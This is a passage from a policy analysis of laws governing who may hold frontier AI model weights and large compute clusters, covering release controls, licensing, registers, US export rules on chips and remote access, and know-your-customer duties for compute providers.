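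A test that treats open and closed models alike would still affect them differently. When researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter and put the model back on sale. The developer of an open model has no equivalent remedy because users can remove the filter. Above some level of capability, an open model would probably fail any serious test, so requiring developers to pass one before release would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of such models. That may be the right result for a sufficiently dangerous model, but legislators should decide it openly.

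### Control at release

A group of US senators has been drafting a bill that would apply before there are any outside holders. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays the terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

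The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. As of 14 September 2026, they had not published a text, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

The power to block a release places no duties on the hospital or anyone else who downloads a model. It also acts at the only moment when a government can still keep all the copies in one place. But it works only on developers within the government's reach. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered, whereas Moonshot released Kimi K3 from Beijing. The power also does nothing about the person with the leaked copy, because a theft is not a release.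 And after the government blocks a release, the developer still has the weights, which thieves may now want even more.

### A ban: the draft superintelligence treaty

The strictest developed proposal for clusters is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. As well as requiring registration and limiting training runs, it would confine clusters above its size limit to declared sites, where an international body could monitor the chips. People could keep smaller numbers of chips elsewhere. The treaty would therefore ban private, unmonitored possession of a large cluster without banning the chips themselves.

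The institute believes that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent AI under control and that building one could end in human extinction. If that is right, the good intentions of most cluster owners offer little protection, because a well-meaning laboratory could cause the disaster by accident. Someone who thinks this unlikely will find it much harder to justify moving the university's 1,000 chips to a guarded building. The university's researchers could still use the chips remotely, but monitors would oversee their work, and they might have to keep sensitive data elsewhere.

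A ban on large clusters is enforceable because few companies make the chips and inspectors can count them. A ban on weights that people have already downloaded would mostly take the weights away from law-abiding holders.

The case for a ban is stronger for leaked weights, because they have no lawful holders to protect. A ban also gives hosting companies a clear reason to remove the file while few copies exist.

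### A licence: dangerous pathogens

The United States already licenses possession of dangerous pathogens, which are easy to reproduce and useful in research. In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by post from a supplier. Possessing them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress began to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996 and extended the rules to possession after someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001.

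The resulting Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, and the government must review the list at least every two years. It works as follows:

- A laboratory applies to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. It states which agents it will hold, where and for what work, and names an official who is responsible for compliance.
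- The FBI checks everyone who will have access. A serious criminal conviction, among other things, disqualifies a person.
- The laboratory keeps an inventory, follows a written security plan and accepts inspections. It must report a theft or loss immediately.
- It may send an agent only to another registered laboratory, with approval in advance.
- Both the registration and each person's clearance expire after three years at most.

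This is called registration in the programme, but it is a licence, because a laboratory may not hold the agent until the government approves. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample does not need to register if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the agent or transfers it to a registered laboratory. The 14-day rule for people who discover unwanted weights serves the same purpose.

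Vetting has limits even here. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, though he died before prosecutors could charge him. He was a scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory, the sort of person a licensing authority would have approved.

The programme is manageable partly because it covers only a few hundred laboratories. A licence with personal vetting would also suit closed frontier models, since a similar number of organisations might need a copy, for instance to host the model or test its safety. It would work badly for an open-weight model, because many more organisations might apply and those refused could still download the weights. If 10,000 organisations applied and each application took 20 hours to review, the work would occupy about 120 officials for a year.

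### The diffusion rule's licence for weights

American export law formally included a licensing system for model weights from January 2025 to November 2026. The diffusion rule added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control list. The entry covered closed weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except models weaker than the best one with published weights. Sending the covered weights abroad, or transferring them within a foreign country, required a licence unless an exception applied.

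BIS intended to refuse most applications from outside a group of trusted countries. It reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of all the model's capabilities, and that further copying would then be hard to prevent. BIS's explanation of the rule was inconsistent, applying a presumption of denial to every application in one passage and promising a presumption of approval for trusted destinations in another. The operative text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, applies the presumption of denial only to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan.

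Companies from the trusted countries often did not need to apply for a licence. A licence exception let them store the weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if the facility met specified security standards. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet those standards, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

The rule also covered models that foreign developers trained on chips under American export controls, which many of them used. It let customers keep using hosted models through an app or API, because BIS wanted to keep the weights in secure places while people elsewhere benefited from the models. It also let permanent employees of companies from the trusted countries work with the weights, whatever their nationality. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic took the opposite approach on both points.

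BIS exempted open weights but expected to revisit its reasons. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also valued small organisations' work with open weights, including research on cyber defence and the development of translation software. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". The gap in cyber capability between open and closed models is narrowing, which bears directly on that judgement.

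However, the rule did not make it unlawful to possess weights. An American with a stolen copy could have kept it on his computer in the United States without an export licence, but would have needed one to send it abroad or share it with most foreign nationals. BIS would have learned which companies applied to move weights, but not who else had them.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether that announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before the rule can take effect.

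In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that Commerce's instruction not to enforce the AI diffusion rule was itself a rule. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion while it prepared a formal rescission. GAO replied that the department had told its staff to ignore the diffusion rule for everyone, and that nothing about this instruction was provisional. The planned rescission did not yet count as a rule because Commerce had not taken the necessary steps, so the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

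GAO could not compel Commerce to enforce the rule, and companies had to judge the risk for themselves. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control statute, so an export made in reliance on the press release might still lead to a case later. A government that wants to suspend a licensing system should amend the rule, so that holders know which law applies.

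BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS deleted 4E091 and several licence exceptions, but kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips and a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

The same November rule can require people who hold chips to obtain a licence. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips never move. A data centre that already supplies significant computing power to companies from China and the other listed countries has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The Malaysian data centre must therefore find out how much computing power its Chinese-owned tenant uses. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift, which makes it hard for an operator to know what it is applying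 for.

### Security duties as a condition of the licence

A licence can require holders to protect what they have. It is hard to say how much protection is enough, since "reasonable security" for a laptop may not be enough for a file that a foreign intelligence service wants. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, define five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

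| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top priority | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

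Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and narrowing the channels through which they could leave. They do not think a company could reach security level 5 (SL5) today without help from the state. A licence can require a security level and let the holder choose how to meet it, and the authority can then hire testers to attack the system with the resources specified for that level. The cost rises steeply with each level, so the required level should depend on the model's capability.

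The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses a similar idea. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they meet the AI Act's cybersecurity duty. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It also records every device and location where the weights are stored, encrypts the weights and restricts access to them.

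The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download. The diffusion rule had a similar exemption, and a licence should include it.

The code binds only developers, which is its main gap as a control on possession. A cloud company or testing laboratory with a copy of a closed model has security duties only if a contract or another law imposes them. A licence could extend developers' duties to anyone with a copy, which matters because a thief will choose the least protected copy.

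A cluster needs security for a different reason, because a thief is unlikely to carry off 1,000 chips but may use them through a stolen account. The university's licence could therefore require strong login checks and a record of large jobs, without demanding protection against a foreign intelligence service.

### A register: Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 required only companies developing the most powerful models to report on their weights, including how they were protected, so someone who obtained a copy later did not have to report it. The duty for large clusters was wider, applying to individuals as well as organisations, and covered each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

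The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President gather information about industries important to national defence. In September 2024 BIS proposed to collect the reports every quarter and expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It never completed the rule, and the duty to report ended when President Trump revoked the order. None of the four holders would have had to report, unless the Malaysian data centre had about as many chips as the largest American companies.

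A register requires little more of a harmless holder than filling in a form. It tells the government where the clusters are, whom to contact in an emergency, and how many holders there are. Because present figures are so poor, that count would help the government decide whether to impose stricter controls. If inspectors find a large undeclared cluster, they have a reason to ask questions without first having to show what it was for.

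A register of weights would be less useful. Thousands of people would have to report copies of an open model, and the list would be out of date within days as holders deleted old models and downloaded new ones. For closed weights, a short register of authorised copies could help investigators trace a leak. But the government would have to guard it closely, because a thief could use it to find the copies.

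### Comparing the forms

A ban, a licence and a register can be combined. For large clusters, a register is a sensible start, with a licence for particular uses that cause concern. A licence with security duties is justified for anyone other than the developer who holds closed frontier weights, and a ban is justified for leaked copies. For open weights, testing before release offers the most protection for the least intrusion, although it cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing. Once the weights are public, licensing users such as hospitals achieves little.

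| Form | Burden on neutral holders | Information gained | Effect on a determined wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control at release | No duties, but they may never get the model | Test results from developers, nothing about holders | Strong if the developer keeps a blocked model secure, none if the model leaks or comes from abroad |
| Ban | Very high for tools in lawful use, almost none for leaked weights | Good for clusters at monitored sites, poor for weights because remaining holders hide them | Strong for large clusters, weak for weights already in circulation |
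| Licence | High, with applications, vetting and inspections | Detailed records of who holds the item, where and why | Excludes people who fail vetting, but not trusted insiders or people with another source |
| Security duties added to a licence | Higher still, rising steeply with the security level | Records of each copy and who can reach it | Makes theft harder, but does nothing about copies already stolen |
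| Register | Low, with a form and regular updates | Names, locations and sizes for those who comply | Little direct effect, but an undeclared cluster gives investigators a lead |

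## Know-your-customer duties for compute providers

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a supplier to identify its customers, check them and act on what it finds. A data centre under this duty must learn who each tenant is, who owns it and roughly what it does with the chips. The duty suits holders like the Malaysian data centre, whose operator has no harmful plans but may have a tenant who does.

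### From banks to data centres

American banks must verify the identity of new customers, find out who owns corporate ones and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. Export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but not from renting them. Egan and Heim also thought that rentals allow finer control than sales, because a provider can limit each customer's computing power and suspend the service at any time, while a seller can do neither after delivering the chips.

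The proposed duty would apply only above a threshold high enough to single out frontier development, and the government would revise that threshold as the frontier moved. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which would need staff able to use the reports. Other countries would need similar rules, since customers could otherwise rent compute abroad.

Such a scheme would be hard to accept if providers had to read their customers' data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that for many purposes they don't, because billing records and basic technical data are enough to tell a large training run from inference. Thousands of chips that run at full load for weeks while constantly exchanging results are probably training a model. Chips that answer users' questions tend to be busier by day than by night. On this basis, the paper proposes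 that providers secure their systems, keep records, verify some of what customers claim, and enforce the rules by cutting customers off.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. It drew on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and on Executive Order 14110. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify each year that they had a programme for doing so. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The rule would also have let Commerce restrict accounts from particular countries or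 persons.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version of the 2024 proposal. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports, although the 2021 order was separate. The November 2026 remote-access rule did not finalize the proposal either. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists ten parts of the federal regulations that the rule amends, and part 7, where the proposed duties would have gone, is not among them. Some sellers of compliance software write as if the 2024 duties were in force, which makes their summaries unreliable for drafters.

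### The choices at each step

The 2024 proposal defined a provider as anyone who rents out computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. That includes companies hosting small websites, which made sense for a rule about hackers, who need only ordinary servers. A rule about AI can cover only companies that rent out AI chips. Either version has to cover resellers, because customers could otherwise avoid checks by renting the same computing resources through them. The law can bind resellers directly, which works if they are within its reach, or make the main provider responsible for them by contract, which works for foreign resellers but requires the provider to do a good deal of policing.

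A duty that applies only to foreign customers still requires a provider to ask every customer for identification, to find out which ones are foreign. A duty that applies only to large customers avoids this, but a large customer can evade it by opening ten small accounts under ten company names. A sensible compromise is a short identity check for everyone who rents AI chips and a full check for anyone who rents at least, say, a tenth of the threshold. With a threshold of 12 million TPP, the full check would start at 76 H100s, so a hospital could rent 16 chips with little more than a company number and a named contact.

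Providers can check the identity of a well-known company fairly easily, but a new company owned by another company is much harder to check. The 2024 proposal would have made providers identify each individual who held at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. A fixed percentage is clear, but owners can arrange their shares to stay below it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 40 per cent of the customer. The Chinese company's interest in the customer is then 24 per cent. If the holding company also appoints most of the customer's directors, the Chinese company controls the customer anyway. A control test covers this arrangement, but the provider has to obtain and read shareholder agreements to apply it.

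The provider can ask customers to state their intended use in writing. This takes almost no effort and gives the provider grounds to end the contract if the statement proves false. The statement's value depends on whether anyone compares it with what the customer does, which the provider can do using load and network measurements. If a tenant says it runs a customer-service chatbot, but its 800 chips work at full load day and night for a month, the provider has reason to ask for an explanation. Requiring the provider to inspect code or training data would reveal more, but it would expose trade secrets and patient records, and customers could defeat the inspection by encrypting their work.

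Records matter because a customer's significance may become clear only later. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after an account closed, while American export law generally requires five. Keeping records longer helps investigators trace a front company's earlier rentals, but it also leaves more passports and payment details for thieves to steal.

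A provider can report every large customer, particular events such as a very large training run, or only what it finds suspicious. Routine reports are easy to prepare and show the government who uses large clusters. Reports based on suspicion use the provider's judgement, but they also encourage it to report too much, because a regulator is more likely to punish a missed case than a useless report.

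The last step is to refuse or cut off a customer. This can conflict with reporting, since a customer that loses its chips will guess that someone has noticed its activity. Banks face the same problem and are not allowed to tell customers about the reports they file. The harm from a mistaken suspension depends on what the customer is running. Developers save the progress of a training run at intervals, so they may lose only a few hours of work. A hospital that runs a diagnostic model on rented chips loses the service at once. A law could let providers immediately suspend large training jobs but require them to give notice before shutting down a running service, except in an emergency.

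### The January 2026 conditions on sales to China

The first of these duties to take effect for AI chips came through export licences. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened case-by-case review for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and made know-your-customer checks by the buyer one of the conditions. The applicant, normally the exporter, must obtain and give BIS a description of the buyer's procedures for keeping out military users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies, including those that would connect remotely.

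The applicant must also list any intended remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. So a Chinese cloud company that wants H200s must tell its American supplier about its Chinese customers before the chips leave the United States.

Buyers who rent out the chips face two further conditions. They and their tenants may not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. They also may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The second condition applies to models of any size and remains in force even though BIS deleted the general export control on model weights in November. Read literally, it would stop a tenant from publishing an open-weight model, since a developer cannot list everyone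 who might download the file. BIS may not have intended that, and a drafter who borrows the condition should say whether publication counts as a transfer.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. That estimate can hardly include the work of checking remote users. Most of the burden falls on the buyer, and both the supplier and BIS rely on the buyer's honesty, although BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of the certification.

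### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Before that, a company with a Chinese parent could not legally receive the most advanced chips, but BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services apparently left it free to rent them, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly appearing among the top importers of AI chips.

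The main new provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

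The rule is less strict on rentals than on sales because BIS reviews rentals case by case. If the Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia tried to buy the chips, BIS would presume that it should refuse the licence, but it has stated no presumption either way for renting them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify which factors BIS will consider for rentals.

#### Two layers of checking

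The duty to check falls first on the company selling the chips. According to Holland & Knight, the supplier must obtain enough information about the data centre's KYC checks to show whether persons in the listed places directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

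This part of the rule sets no minimum shareholding, and Holland & Knight think it extends the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control. National Law Review reports that BIS's stated reason was to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A Chinese group that sold 51 per cent of its Singapore subsidiary to a friendly investor, but still chose the managers, would not avoid the rule.

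A customer with no Chinese shareholders also counts under the rule if it trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Providing models is a very broad category. If a Thai developer rents chips to train a translation model and sells it to a hundred businesses, one of which is Chinese, the data centre it rents from may fall under the rule. A data centre can ask its tenants whether they do contract training, but it can hardly keep track of everyone they sell to.

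Suppliers cannot avoid these controls by building the chips into a foreign product. Export law normally exempts foreign goods with small amounts of American content, but not if the supplier knows, at any point in the supply chain, that someone will use the product for the prohibited purpose.

#### Linked sites and later changes

The 12 million TPP can be at one data centre or spread across several that are linked, including digitally. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would add the sites' computing power together, and whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

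TPP measures speed, so the trigger doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese-owned company that rents 800 H100s for a day puts the data centre over the threshold, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it can perform about 320 times as many operations. Drafters worried about training should consider a second threshold for total operations over, say, six months.

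Each provider also counts only the chips at its own linked sites. A company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers, and each provider would correctly find itself below the threshold. If the company then trained one model across all ten, using methods that work over slow links, the sites might count as linked, but no single provider would know. Only a government that collected reports from all ten could calculate the total.

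A data centre also needs a licence if it starts to supply Chinese-owned companies above the threshold after buying its chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). National Law Review reports that they must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on KYC checks. BIS can write to an individual company to require a licence for transactions that would not otherwise need one.

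Data centres that miss the 17 February 2027 deadline for licensing existing services "face future export restrictions". Meeting the deadline depends on BIS as much as on the applicant. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence by the deadline. A drafter can avoid this gap by letting existing services continue until the agency decides on any application received before the deadline.

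#### An older rule with a new meaning

BIS also reinterpreted an existing control. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the listed places. BIS now maintains that these words have always covered a data centre abroad if such a company uses more than half of the data centre's total computing power. It asks companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

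Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with 17 years of advice that renting out computing power was not an export. The assertions also give operators a reason not to examine their customers thoroughly, because an operator that does so now may discover that it has been in breach since 2023, and its new records could then serve as evidence against it. Katten recommend taking legal advice before making any disclosure. A legislature could encourage honest checks by promising not to use the results to punish rentals that providers reasonably thought lawful at the time.

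#### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system". Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the next video on a social media site. A system that generates text, images, software or other content does not qualify. BIS regards recommender systems as a lesser threat to national security, but the supplier must still file a report giving the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out.

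It is unclear how far anyone can rely on this exception. The summary and the operative text both provide it, but Katten point to a passage in BIS's explanation that says data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The operative text would normally prevail over an explanation, but Katten advise confirming with BIS first.

Even if the exception stands, a data centre will find it hard to enforce. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, but a social media company can train a recommender one week and a chatbot the next on the same chips. Measurements of load and network traffic may not distinguish the two, so the data centre would largely have to rely on what the customer tells it.

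#### The five added countries

Chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting other officials. BIS considers each country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement when it reviews an application, which gives these governments a reason to tighten their own rules.

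A supplier needs no licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must report such transactions to BIS every month, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. Holland & Knight describe a similar new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Legal 500 regards the Emirates' position as a continuation of the favourable treatment the country received in July, with a presumption of approval for most applications.

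Section 744.24 also applies to American-owned data centres. One in Malaysia can receive chips without the new Malaysian licence, but it still has to count what it rents to Chinese-owned customers.

### A worked example

Suppose that the Malaysian data centre belongs to a local company and has 20,000 H100s at two sites, which share workloads and therefore count as linked. Three of its 40 customers need a closer look:

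- The company with the Chinese parent rents 400 chips at the northern site.
- A Singapore reseller rents 600 chips at the southern site. It supplies 250 of them to another subsidiary of the same Chinese parent and the rest to unconnected local businesses.
- A Thai developer rents 150 chips at the northern site and uses all of them to train a model for a different Chinese company.

The operator multiplies the relevant chips by 15,840 TPP each.

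| Customer | Chips that count | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Company with the Chinese parent | 400 | 6,336,000 |
| Reseller | 250 | 3,960,000 |
| Thai developer | 150 | 2,376,000 |
| Total | 800 | 12,672,000 |

The total exceeds 12,000,000, so on this count the operator needs a licence. An operator that looked only at the nationality of its direct customers' owners would have counted just 400 chips. If the sites were not linked, the northern one would have 8,712,000 TPP and the southern one 3,960,000, both below the threshold.

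It is unclear whether the threshold applies to all covered companies combined or to each corporate group separately. The operative wording refers to access by "companies", and WilmerHale read it as counting what all the covered companies receive. But BIS's explanation also refers to computing power for "an entity", and Katten advise tracking the amount for each customer group. If the threshold applies to each group separately, the Chinese parent's two subsidiaries together have 650 chips, or 10,296,000 TPP, the Thai developer's client has 2,376,000 TPP, and the operator needs no licence under section 744.24. Until BIS settles the point, a cautious operator will use the combined total. A drafter can settle it by adding "in total" or "to any one corporate group".

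If the reseller refuses to say who its customers are, the operator cannot show that any of the reseller's 600 chips are outside the rule, and the cautious total rises to 1,150 chips, or 18,216,000 TPP. A contract that requires resellers to disclose their customers' owners, and lets the operator suspend resellers that don't, is more useful here than monitoring.

If the reseller cooperates, the operator has three options. It can apply for a licence, by 17 February 2027 if it was already supplying these customers before the rule appeared. It can take back 43 chips, which leaves 757 and a total of 11,990,880 TPP. Or it can separate the two sites so that they no longer share work, although it would lose the efficiency it linked them to gain. The older control is not a problem, since Chinese-owned companies use far fewer than half of the 20,000 chips.

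If the operator buys more chips, its supplier will need a licence in any case, because the chips are going to Malaysia and the operator is not American. The supplier will ask for the same customer information, so the operator will save time by having it ready.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have run KYC programmes long enough to give some idea of what they cost and achieve. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects American banks' reports, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review*. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement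 followed up on a median of 4 per cent of these reports. The 19 institutions spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or $3,750 per suspicious activity report, though the money also paid for identity checks and millions of routine reports on cash transactions.

The institute wanted lighter duties, and its follow-up figure leaves out investigators who search the database without contacting the bank. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), GAO estimated that more than 72 per cent of the personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that European authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further. These findings are compatible, because most reports may prompt no further investigation while the whole collection can still help someone who already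 has a name to search for.

Előd Takáts (2011) explained why banks file so many reports in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. If the government fines banks for failing to report but not for reporting too much, banks protect themselves by reporting almost anything, and investigators struggle to find the informative reports. Larger fines can then leave investigators worse informed.

Banks also avoid customers who are expensive to check. For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80 per cent had closed accounts for reasons connected with money-laundering risk. The same proportion limited or refused accounts for types of customer that drew closer attention from regulators, including businesses that handle a lot of cash for ordinary reasons.

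Identity checks can be poor. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any identity documents.

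This last result probably carries over best, because a front company can rent chips as easily as it can open a bank account. A data centre that accepts a certificate of incorporation as proof of ownership relies on firms like the ones in the experiment. Customer-dropping is likely to carry over too. A data centre earning a small margin on a tenant with one Chinese shareholder may find it cheaper to end the contract than to investigate, even if the tenant is well below the threshold.

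Compute providers need not file as many reports as banks, because they have far fewer large customers. If Google's five million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, there are about 20 million worldwide. Even if all of them were rented out in blocks of 758, there could be only about 26,000 customers at a time, and the real number must be much lower because the owners use many of the chips themselves. A threshold of 16 chips would allow up to 1.25 million. The threshold therefore largely determines whether officials can read the reports.

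It is harder to say whether compute providers' reports would be as useful as banks' reports. Bank investigators look for the proceeds of crime and have decades of cases to learn from. Training a large model is usually lawful, and few people have experience recognising a dangerous training run from billing and network data. Compute reports might be most useful for establishing who rents large amounts of capacity, while reports of suspicious activity might matter less.

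### Privacy, small providers and domestic customers

Under the November rule, a data centre gives information about its tenants to its chip supplier, which passes it to BIS on request. A tenant may not want a foreign government to know how much computing power it rents. It may also not want the supplier to know, since some companies in the AI supply chain compete with their customers' customers. An independent auditor could inspect the data centre's customer list and certify only the total TPP that goes to covered companies. The rule's standard is "sufficient information", so a drafter who prefers this method should state that a certificate is enough.

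The ownership test depends on where an owner is located or has its headquarters, not on citizenship. A company in Singapore is not covered merely because its owner, who lives there, is a Chinese citizen. A hurried compliance officer may well judge by names or passports instead, so the law or its guidance should rule this out.

Small providers pay proportionately more for compliance, because a provider with 100 chips needs much the same software and legal advice as one with 10,000. Among the 11 banks in GAO's 2020 report, complying with anti-money-laundering rules cost each of the three smallest about 2 per cent of operating expenses, and each of the three largest under 1 per cent. Verifying customers' identity was the most expensive part, averaging 29 per cent of the compliance cost.

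An exemption for small providers is safe if the danger comes only from large training runs. A provider with fewer than 758 H100s and no linked sites cannot exceed the November threshold on its own. Its supplier may still demand the full customer file out of caution, so an explicit exemption would help. If the danger is misuse of a finished model, small providers matter more, because 18 chips are enough to run a compressed copy of Kimi K3. They would then need a simpler duty rather than an exemption, perhaps met through a shared service that verifies a customer once for many providers.

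American rules barely affect customers inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks only for foreign customers, and the November rule applies only to chips that have left the country. National Law Review notes that the November rule, by its terms, does not cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States. A Chinese-owned company that loses its 800 chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent 800 in Virginia, and section 744.24 would not prevent this. American investigators could at least serve a court order on the Virginia provider, but they would first have to know which provider it was.

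If the purpose is to limit dangerous training, a duty that applies to every customer above a high threshold, wherever the customer and the chips are, would match the risk more closely than a duty limited to foreign customers. Americans can misuse a cluster too, and a foreign buyer can set up an American company in a few days. It would also spare providers from deciding who counts as foreign before they know whether they have to check. There is a case for treating foreign and American customers differently, since export law concerns foreign access and checking every American customer would burden many people with no foreign connection.

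## How much suspicion should trigger a duty

A supplier rarely knows that a customer means harm. More often it notices something suspicious, such as a customer's refusal to name its owners, so the law has to specify how much suspicion obliges the supplier to act. Drafters can choose from several established phrases, which range roughly from "suspects" to "knows".

### From suspicion to knowledge

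The main English authority on bare suspicion is the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006). Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars and claimed wages for people who did no work there, and the money went into her bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that "any inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might come from crime was enough to convict her of helping him keep it. The Court of Appeal thought this standard was too low. To suspect something, a person must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the person doesn't need firm evidence. The court still upheld the conviction because the case against her was strong.

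Her lawyer argued that Parliament must have meant a suspicion based on reasonable grounds. The judges refused to add those words because a neighbouring section of the same Act contained them. A drafter who wants to require reasonable grounds therefore has to include the words explicitly.

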